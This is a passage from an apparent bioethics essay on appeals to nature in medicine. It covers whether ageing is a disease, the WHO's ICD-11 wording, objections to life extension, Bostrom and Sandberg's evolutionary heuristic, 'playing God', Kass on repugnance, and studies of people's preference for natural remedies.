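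A different model gave more support to the idea that evolution selected for ageing. In *A scenario for an evolutionary selection of ageing*, Roget, Macmurray and colleagues (2024) simulated competition between two populations of simple asexual organisms that started with equal fitness. In one population, the offspring of older parents began to decline from birth. With moderate competition and a low mutation rate, this population died out less often and produced nearly three times as many descendants as the other, apparently because it explored new genetic combinations faster. The simulation shows that ageing could be an adaptation under some assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe human ancestors.

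Most specialists remain unconvinced that ageing is programmed. Aggour and Salguero-Gómez (2026) report that most modern accounts treat ageing as an evolutionary by-product, and that the evidence for the newer programmed theories is much less developed. Mc Auley doubts that one theory fits every species. In one study of 52 turtle and tortoise species in zoos, about three-quarters of the species aged slowly or hardly at all.

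If the dissenters were right, Callahan's biological claim would be true, but his conclusion still wouldn't follow, because a trait can benefit a population's genes without being good for the people who have it. For example, one newer theory is that ageing evolved to limit the spread of chronic infections. Learning this would give a patient with arthritis no reason to refuse treatment, especially if doctors could control infections in other ways.

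### Caplan's argument that ageing is unnatural

The American bioethicist Arthur Caplan used the evolutionary theory to answer people who think it wrong to interfere with ageing because it is natural. IEET, the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes long passages from his 2005 article. His argument is roughly this:

1. If it is wrong to treat ageing because it is natural, that must be because ageing is universal or because it has a function.
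2. Being universal does not make a condition wrong to treat. Nearly everyone gets colds and tooth decay.
3. Ageing has no function. It is a by-product of selection for reproductive success early in life.
4. So it is not intrinsically wrong to try to slow, reverse or cure ageing.

*Has aging ever been considered healthy?* quotes the biologist Elie Metchnikoff, who wrote in 1903 that calling ageing normal because everyone ages makes as much sense as calling pain in childbirth normal. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* describes an imaginary country called Nofruit, where everyone has scurvy. Its scientists don't look for a cure because people there consider scurvy natural.

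Caplan's conclusion seems right, but he also claimed that ageing is unnatural, and the argument does not show that. The redness of blood has no function either, as it is a by-product of the chemistry that carries oxygen, but nobody calls it unnatural. Ageing is natural in several ordinary senses, since it happens without deliberate human action and is typical of the species. Caplan needs only the weaker claim that being natural in these senses is no reason to leave ageing alone.

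Caplan's first step also omits some possibilities. A religious opponent may believe that God intended people to live for a limited time, a view Caplan sets aside because it is not a scientific explanation. Kass could say that ageing is good for people whether or not it has a function. The evolutionary theory refutes neither view, but it removes the support that Kass hoped to find in biology.

### Boorse's definition of health

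Caplan went on to say that ageing could reasonably count as a disease. Whether it counts as one depends on the definition of disease, particularly how it treats age.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the most influential biological definition of disease in the 1970s. He defined the function of each part of the body by what it contributes to survival and reproduction now, so his account does not need the evolutionary history on which selected-effect functions depend. A part functions normally if it works at least as efficiently as is typical for people of the same sex and age group. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level.

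The age clause in Boorse's definition changes which kidneys count as healthy. Kidneys typically filter about 115 millilitres of fluid from the blood each minute in people in their twenties, and about 75 in people over 70. A woman of 75 whose kidneys filter 75 millilitres is healthy by Boorse's definition, but compared with adults of all ages, her kidneys would be working poorly. The clause also means that normal ageing can never be a disease, because whatever typically happens to people of 80 is normal for people of 80. Only unusual decline counts as disease, such as dementia, which most people of that age do not have, or progeria, in which children seem to age very fast.

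Boorse had a good reason to include age. Without it, a six-year-old girl would count as diseased because she can't conceive. *Why We Should Not Characterize Aging as a Disease* (Al-Juhany, 2025) describes Gunnar De Winter's alternative of comparing adults with all other adults. De Winter feared that once doctors divide people by age, they could also divide them by diet or by where they live, until they learned nothing from the comparison. His proposal avoids counting the six-year-old as diseased and makes ageing a disease, but it also seems to make the menopause a disease, which many women would reject.

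Al-Juhany replies that biology does not determine which age group a person should be compared with. A doctor who wants to know whether a 75-year-old patient has something unusual wrong with her should compare her with other people of 75, while a researcher who wants to know what she has lost since her youth should compare her with people of 25. Both comparisons are accurate.

Whether ageing is classed as a disease matters less for treatment than it may seem. Doctors relieve pain in childbirth and prescribe contraceptives, although neither childbirth nor fertility is a disease. First Things' *Thinking About Aging* argues that even if ageing is natural and disease is not, it is hard to favour treating disease but oppose slowing ageing, because slowing ageing might prevent disease better than treating illnesses one at a time.

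Al-Juhany therefore asks what would happen if people called ageing a disease, and concludes that they shouldn't. In experiments with invented job applications, employers replied less often to applicants who attributed a gap in employment to an illness such as cancer. Al-Juhany fears that the label would make employers even more reluctant to hire older people. The worry is reasonable, though Al-Juhany accepts that nobody knows whether the label would have this effect.

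### "Old age" in the WHO's classification

The World Health Organization (WHO) had to decide what to call ageing when it revised the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that countries use for death statistics, insurance payments and research. In *Classifying aging as a disease in the context of ICD-11*, Zhavoronkov and Bhullar (2015), who both worked for companies that develop drugs, urged the WHO to give ageing a usable disease code so that funders and companies would have more reason to develop treatments.

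The WHO did not go that far. *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11* (Rabheru, Byles and Kalache, 2022) reports that the WHO proposed to replace the previous edition's code for "senility", a word that had become insulting, with one for "old age". The new code was in a chapter on symptoms and signs, not diseases. The WHO also added a code that doctors could attach to other diagnoses to mark them as "ageing-related", meaning caused by "pathological processes" of later life.

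Campaigners objected, most loudly in Brazil, where their slogan was "old age is not a disease". They feared that a doctor who could write "old age" on a chart might stop looking for a treatable illness. After a meeting in October 2021, the WHO replaced "old age" with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". Intrinsic capacity means all of a person's physical and mental abilities. The WHO also changed "pathological" to "biological" in the other code.

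Both sides found something to welcome in the change. Rabheru and colleagues, who had campaigned for it, saw it as a victory over prejudice against old people. The International Longevity Alliance, which campaigns for research into longer life, pointed out that the two codes still make ageing a target for treatment. The wording is still not completely settled. Find-A-Code's *MG2A Ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity* (2026), which reproduces the January 2026 release, shows "old age" as deprecated but still lists "ageing" and "senile" as synonyms.

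The two sides disagreed mainly about how doctors, insurers and drug companies would use the words "pathological" and "biological", and no discovery about ageing prompted the change from one to the other. The campaigners' fear about missed diagnoses also applies to death certificates. Queen Elizabeth II died in 2022 at 96, and her certificate gave "old age" as the only cause, without identifying what had gone wrong in her body.

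### Boredom

Several common objections to much longer lives do not depend on nature. One is that people would become bored. Kass asked whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 per cent more games, and Callahan observed that even healthy, affluent people usually want to retire. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a play by Karel Čapek in which a woman has taken an elixir and has been 42 years old for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has happened to her, and she no longer cares about anything.

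Someone can accept this argument without appealing to nature. If very long lives are tedious, they would be tedious even if human beings had evolved to live 300 years. The argument also gives a reason to stop extending their lives only to people who are actually bored. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025) discusses Ingemar Patrick Linden's proposal of "contingent immortality", in which people could live as long as they liked, perhaps by taking a pill that prevented ageing. Someone who had had enough could stop taking it and grow old.

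*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) argues that human beings can't know whether an ageless existence would be better or worse than theirs, so it is irrational for them to devote themselves to achieving it. This is a fair warning about agelessness, which nobody has experienced. It is much less persuasive when applied to a drug that gave people of 70 the health of people of 60, because plenty of people have been healthy at 60 and can say what it was like.

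In "Why I Hope to Die at 75" (2014), the physician Ezekiel Emanuel appeals to decline instead of boredom. He argues that after 75 people lose so much physically and mentally that their remaining years burden them and those who love them. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) replies that research on ageing has advanced rapidly since Emanuel's essay. Researchers have long been able to nearly double a worm's lifespan by silencing a single gene, though that doesn't show that anything similar will work in people. But if a treatment did keep people well for longer, Emanuel's argument would be a reason to use it.

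### Fairness and overcrowding

The best argument for something like Callahan's policy is about fairness. If a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who would benefit equally, one aged 25 and the other 85, many people would give it to the younger patient because the older one has already had 60 more years. This reasoning, often called the fair innings argument, compares how much life each patient has had and does not require a natural span. But it applies only when people compete for something scarce, so it gives no reason to withhold a cheap drug that would keep the older patient healthy and might free some beds.

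Others fear that only the rich would get the treatments. That would be unjust, but the usual remedy is to make a treatment more widely available. When HIV drugs were too expensive for most patients in Africa, campaigners demanded lower prices and did not ask rich countries to stop using the drugs.

People also worry that the old would leave no room for the young. Callahan quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that "when death is postponed, so is promotion". Fixed terms of office and compulsory retirement could open up positions, but they don't limit the size of the population, which depends on births as well as deaths. Even if nobody in a generation or its descendants ever died, the population would never be more than twice as large as the first generation, provided every couple had exactly one child. Each new generation would be half the size of the one before it, and 1 + ½ + ¼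 and so on never exceeds 2.

So a society could avoid overcrowding without anyone having to die, but it would have fewer and fewer children, and Kass's argument about renewal would then fully apply. A world of experienced adults with hardly any young people might well be duller and less willing to change. Whether longer lives would justify this is a question about the value of children and new ideas. That question already arises in countries such as South Korea, where people age as they always have but women have, on average, fewer than one child each.

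## Caution about changing nature and the charge of playing God

A doctor who sees nothing sacred in the human lifespan may still hesitate to prescribe a new drug that slows ageing. Human bodies are complicated and nobody fully understands them. Everyone alive today descends from people whose bodies worked well enough for them to have children, so a change could easily make things worse. The Nuffield Council called this attitude the wisdom of nature. In its modest form, it treats nature as evidence about what is safe. It assumes that people should avoid risks they have no good reason to take, but it doesn't assume that natural things are good.

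The history of medicine gives the argument some support. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, mention the claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. Since then, health authorities have recommended drugs and diets, sometimes based on large trials, that turned out to be harmful. Improving something that works is also harder than repairing something broken. A mechanic who finds a snapped belt knows what to fix, but making a sound engine run better takes a deeper understanding of engines.

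### Why haven't we already evolved that way?

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, two researchers at Oxford, thought this caution was partly right and wanted a way to find the exceptions. Their heuristic, or rule of thumb, is to ask of any proposed enhancement why human beings have not already evolved to be that way. By an enhancement they mean something that makes a part of the body or mind work better than its normal healthy state, or that adds a new ability. It need not be desirable, since few people want sweat glands that produce more sweat. They think a good answer to the question will usually be of one of three kinds:

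- Conditions have changed. A trait that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit people with supermarkets and desk jobs.
- People value something other than fitness. It is no mystery that human beings never evolved a switch for turning off their fertility, but many people are glad to have contraception.
- Natural selection could not produce the improvement, or has not had time to.

If none of these answers fits, they suspect that the enhancement has a hidden drawback. For example, one imaginary drug might give people more mental energy, and another might let them sleep less. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. People who often went hungry could not have fed a brain that used more, but people with plenty of food can, so the first drug passes the test. The second does not pass yet, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't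 fully understand what else it does.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) uses the appendix to illustrate the limits of natural selection. Before surgery and antibiotics, appendicitis often killed people young, so having no appendix might have raised fitness. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected. If an appendix could only shrink gradually, natural selection would have acted against the early steps, whereas a surgeon can remove the whole organ at once. Selection can also be very slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to spread from one copy in 10,000 to half the population.

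### Aspirin and blood clots

Blood that clots quickly can save an injured person's life, but clots in the arteries of the heart or brain cause heart attacks and strokes. A low daily dose of aspirin makes blood clot less readily. If that is an improvement, why doesn't human blood already clot less readily?

Bostrom and Sandberg answer that conditions have changed. Our ancestors were at high risk of being wounded, so fast clotting was worth some extra risk to the heart. Most people today are much less likely to bleed to death.

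Another answer is that fitness differs from what people value. Natural selection is weak late in life, so it did little to prevent heart attacks in old age, but a man of 70 has good reason to avoid one whether or not it would affect how many descendants he has.

Natural selection also has limits. Ideally, blood would clot at every wound and never inside a diseased artery. But when a fatty deposit in an artery bursts, it exposes the blood to some of the same substances as a cut does, so it may be hard for any clotting system to respond to one and not the other. A doctor has information that the body lacks, so she can give aspirin to a man who has had a heart attack but not to his healthy daughter, and she can tell him to stop before an operation.

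Aspirin therefore passes the test in all three ways, and for many years doctors recommended it to people with no history of heart disease. But in 2018 researchers reported on a trial of about 19,000 healthy older people in Australia and the United States. Compared with a placebo, low-dose aspirin did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease, and it raised the risk of serious bleeding. Aspirin still helps many people who have already had a heart attack. A good answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's question removes one reason to expect harm, but only a trial can show whether a drug does more good than harm in a particular group of patients. Bostrom and Sandberg made a similar point about body fat, writing that even if there is no general reason to keep our evolved appetite, we still have to find out which ways of changing it are safe.

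The argument from the wisdom of nature also does not support letting a patient die of pneumonia. Natural selection favoured lungs that resist infection, and it did not favour the infection for the patient's benefit. Powell, Kahane and Savulescu (2012) point out in *Evolution, Genetic Engineering, and Human Enhancement* that even people who defer to evolution could accept treatments for ageing if, as most biologists think, ageing is a result of evolutionary "neglect".

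### Is natural selection a good engineer?

In 2003 Kass's council on bioethics described the human body and mind as "highly complex and delicately balanced" after eons of evolution, and warned that any ill-considered attempt to improve them would almost certainly put them at risk. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking evolution's chains*, think such warnings rest on a comparison between natural selection and a master engineer, which they reject. An engineer can plan ahead and usually works for the benefit of the people who will use the product, while natural selection does neither.

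*The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* discusses one of Buchanan's examples, vitamin C. Most mammals make their own, but our ancestors lost the ability about forty million years ago through a random mutation. The loss probably did little harm to animals that ate a lot of fruit. But sailors on long voyages died of scurvy because of this fault, which an engineer would have repaired after noticing it.

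Powell and Buchanan conclude that deliberate genetic modification could improve human lives more reliably than evolution does, because people, unlike natural selection, can aim at well-being. Their related chapter, *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2014), calls ordinary evolution "unintentional genetic modification". The term is a useful reminder that genes change even when people leave them alone, since every child is born with dozens of new mutations that nobody has tested.

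They also have two objections to Bostrom and Sandberg's use of evolutionary history as grounds for caution. One is that it relies on the same "strong adaptationist" picture as the engineer comparison, in which natural selection has shaped most traits for a good reason. Bostrom and colleagues reply that nobody has to believe evolution is a great engineer. They suppose it for the sake of argument, to look for the places where it is false. That reply is fair but doesn't cover every case. Someone who can't explain why a trait evolved is still supposed to suspect a hidden benefit, and a trait that arose by accident may not have one.

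The other objection is that the reason a trait evolved is only indirect evidence of what will happen if somebody changes it now. Powell and Buchanan would look instead at what genes do as a body develops. This seems right. Some people are born with inactive copies of a gene called PCSK9. They have unusually low cholesterol and few heart attacks, and they seem otherwise healthy. Drug companies used this discovery to develop drugs that block the protein the gene makes. These people's health was much better evidence that blocking the protein would be safe than any theory about why the gene evolved.

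There are still good reasons for caution despite these objections. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, because people born without working copies of it resist most strains of HIV. But such people also seem more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus, and his changes did not match the natural variant that scientists had studied. Almeida and Diogo (2019), in *Human enhancement*, stress that a single gene often has several effects. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, defends genetic enhancement against some common fears but says that the usual editing method is still not safe or robust enough for human embryos.

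He Jiankui's experiment was reckless because it exposed healthy embryos to unknown risks, which they could pass on to their own children, when safer ways to avoid HIV already existed. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a drug with unknown long-term effects because the alternative is so bad. How much caution a change deserves depends on how well people understand it, whether they can reverse it, and what will happen without it. Whether the change is artificial doesn't matter, so a new herbal remedy deserves as much caution as a new synthetic one.

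### What people mean by "playing God"

Critics have accused scientists of playing God for fertilising human eggs in a laboratory and for altering the genes of cattle to prevent horns from growing. *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications* reports that secular critics of synthetic biology are more likely to use the phrase than theologians are.

People make the charge of playing God against both ending life and prolonging it. The Vatican made it against euthanasia in its 2020 letter on the dying. *Analysis of content and online public responses to media articles* quotes a Daily Mail reader who thought in 2021 that it was better to let nature take its course than to go on "inserting organs from dead people and playing God". Most opponents of euthanasia accept heart transplants, so their complaint must be more specific than the reader's.

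A religious believer who accuses people of playing God may mean that they are trespassing on God's domain. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* gives the ethicist Laura Hartman's version, in which some tasks belong to God, so people who take them on do wrong, and bad consequences will probably follow. It is hard to tell which tasks these are. As Hume argued, changing the time of a death can't be enough to make an act a trespass.

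Larry Locke (2020), in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, further objects that once people can edit embryos, parents who decide not to also control their child's genes. He argues that both choices would then be playing God, and they can't both be wrong. This does not show that editing is acceptable, because God could tell people to leave genes alone, just as a landlord can tell a tenant to leave the heating alone even though that also affects the temperature. But some theologians think that God wants people to share in the work of creation, and studying genes will not show which side is right.

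Others who speak of playing God are complaining about arrogance. The American philosopher Michael Sandel criticises the desire to control everything about ourselves and our children, though he does not use the phrase, and he fears that people will stop seeing life as a gift. Kass, who shares many of his worries, observed that "the giftedness of nature also includes smallpox and malaria". Arrogance is a fault, and patients have died because a surgeon was too proud to ask for a second opinion. But a vain surgeon can perform the same transplant as a modest one, and the patient has the same reason to want it. Kudlek (2021), in *Is human enhancement intrinsically bad?*, similarly denies that a desire for mastery makes enhancement bad in itself.

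The charge can also mean that people have acquired God's power without God's wisdom. The Daily Mail reader asked who would be to blame if a child saved by a transplant later suffered horrific events. But nobody can foresee the future of a child who falls into a river either, and it would be monstrous not to pull her out. Ignorance is a better reason to hold back when waiting would reveal something, or when a mistake would be permanent. So it usually counts more against ending a life than against prolonging one, as the mistaken prognosis for Karen Ann Quinlan suggests.

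Finally, the complaint may be that some people have unfair power over others. In the early 1960s, doctors in Seattle had a machine that could keep people with kidney failure alive, but they could not treat everyone who needed it. A committee made up mostly of laypeople decided who would get treatment, and its members considered the patients' income, occupation and churchgoing. It became known as the God committee. It was prolonging lives, but the patients it turned down died, and they had good reason to resent being judged on whether they went to church. In 1972 Congress removed the need to choose by agreeing to pay for the treatment of nearly everyone with kidney failure, though the machine was no more natural than before.

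This complaint is strongest against a doctor who ends the life of a patient who has not asked to die. It is much weaker against a doctor who helps a patient die at her own request, provided nobody has pressured her. Parents who edit an embryo's genes are deciding for someone who can't refuse. They already make many such decisions, about diet and schooling for example, but a child can't later reject her genes as she can her parents' religion.

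Someone who makes the charge may have all four complaints in mind, but each complaint needs its own answer. A successful safety trial would reassure a person who worries about ignorance but not one who believes that God has forbidden the procedure. Scientists could therefore reassure only some of these critics by showing that their work is safe and effective, which Larry Locke hopes will largely answer the charge.

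### Kass on the wisdom of repugnance

Some people feel sure that a technology is wrong but can't say why. Kass defended them in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay on human cloning. He admitted revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". His examples included incest between father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He thought anyone who objected to such things entirely on the basis of a theory would be missing something.

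Kass was worried about technologies that would distort activities he considered central to human life, such as having children. He didn't object to them simply because they were artificial. Kudlek quotes a later passage in which Kass says that artificial means are "absolutely welcome" in healing, so their being unnatural can't be all that troubles people about enhancement.

The main objection is that disgust has supported much prejudice. In 1958, only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup pollsters that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Many of the others found such marriages repugnant, and they were wrong. Powell and colleagues accept that some repugnance may be justified, but they can't see how Kass would distinguish it from the bigoted kind.

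Kass could answer that people have also used reasoning to defend prejudice, and nobody concludes that they should stop reasoning. That is true, but people can check an argument by examining its premises, and disgust has none. They can only ask what caused the disgust and whether anything is wrong with its object. There is plenty wrong with incest, including a parent's power over a child and the damage to the family, whereas the only thing behind disgust at interracial marriage was prejudice. Disgust may be a good reason to look harder at a new technology, but it is a poor reason to forbid one if people have looked for a long time and found nothing wrong.

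It can be difficult to find out why people feel disgust at moving genes between species. Some biologists hope to calm it by pointing out that viruses have carried genes into animals, including our ancestors, for millions of years. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* replies that this misses the point because the critics object to human interference, whether or not genes also move between species in nature. If the biologists infer that moving genes is acceptable because viruses do it, they are also appealing to nature, and viruses cause smallpox too, so the fact that they do something doesn't make it acceptable.

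### Experiments on the preference for the natural

Psychologists have tested whether people prefer natural things because they think them safer. In 2004 Paul Rozin and colleagues published two studies, one of undergraduates and one of a representative sample of American adults. They asked participants to choose between natural and artificial versions of foods and medicines. Most preferred the natural version, especially of foods, and many said it was healthier. The great majority of those who preferred the natural version still did when asked to suppose that the two were equally healthy or, for medicines, equally effective. More than half of this group still preferred it even when told that the two were chemically identical.

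In 2016, Brian Meier and Courtney Lappas reported five studies of drug choice. Participants imagined having a medical problem and chose between a natural drug and a synthetic one. In the first two studies, about 79 per cent chose the natural drug although they were told that the two were equally safe and effective. In two others, about 20 per cent chose it even when told that it was less safe or less effective.

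These results suggest that the preference is often about more than safety, but many of Meier and Lappas's participants may not have believed what the researchers told them. They rated the natural drug as safer despite the description, and the bigger the difference they saw, the more likely they were to choose it. *Physicochemical and Sensory Evaluation of Sustainable Plant-Based Homopolymers*, a paper on cosmetic ingredients, says that a later study by Meier and others also traced the preference mainly to beliefs about safety. Rozin's chemically identical products are better evidence that safety is not the only reason, because it is hard to see how two identical substances could differ in safety. Safety alone also does not easily explain why a minority of people chose a drug that they knew to be worse.

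The preference for what is natural varies with the people and the product. According to *People's perceptions of, willingness-to-take preventive remedies and their willingness-to-vaccinate*, it is strongest for remedies that prevent illness. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* reports that people have stronger moral objections to drugs that improve thinking if the drugs are artificial. But it also describes a survey of 326 Canadian medical students whose attitudes to natural and pharmaceutical enhancers did not differ significantly. Medical knowledge may reduce the preference, but one survey of students can't establish that.

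Two papers from 2026 describe similar attitudes to psychedelic drugs, which researchers are testing as treatments for mental illness. *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use* reports a 2023 international survey of 6,379 people. Three-quarters preferred natural sources of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and about half believed that the source of a psychedelic affects what it does to a person. Most respondents had probably taken psychedelics, so their answers may not reflect the general public's views. For *Anything that helps*, researchers interviewed cancer patients and their carers. Nearly all preferred naturally occurring substances, and one said "that's natural, that's good", but their comments about the source of the drugs were often contradictory.

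In 2019, Adam Waytz and Liane Young published seven studies of people's aversion to playing God. People judged scientific procedures more harshly if they thought the procedures involved playing God, and those with a stronger general aversion to it were less willing to fund the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research. Waytz and Young think the aversion comes from a belief that such procedures violate the natural order. But someone who already dislikes a procedure because it seems dangerous may call it playing God to express that dislike, which could also explain the correlation between the two judgments.

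These experiments cannot show that preferring natural things is a mistake. A widow who refuses to exchange her wedding ring for a chemically identical one is not confused about chemistry, because she cares where the ring came from. Someone may likewise care that a remedy came from a plant, and loses nothing by choosing it if it works as well as the alternative. The choice is a mistake if it depends on a false belief, such as that natural substances can't be poisonous, and the mistake can be very harmful. In a 2018 study of Americans with curable cancers, those who used alternative medicine instead of standard treatment were about two and a half times as likely to die during the study as similar patients who had standard treatment.
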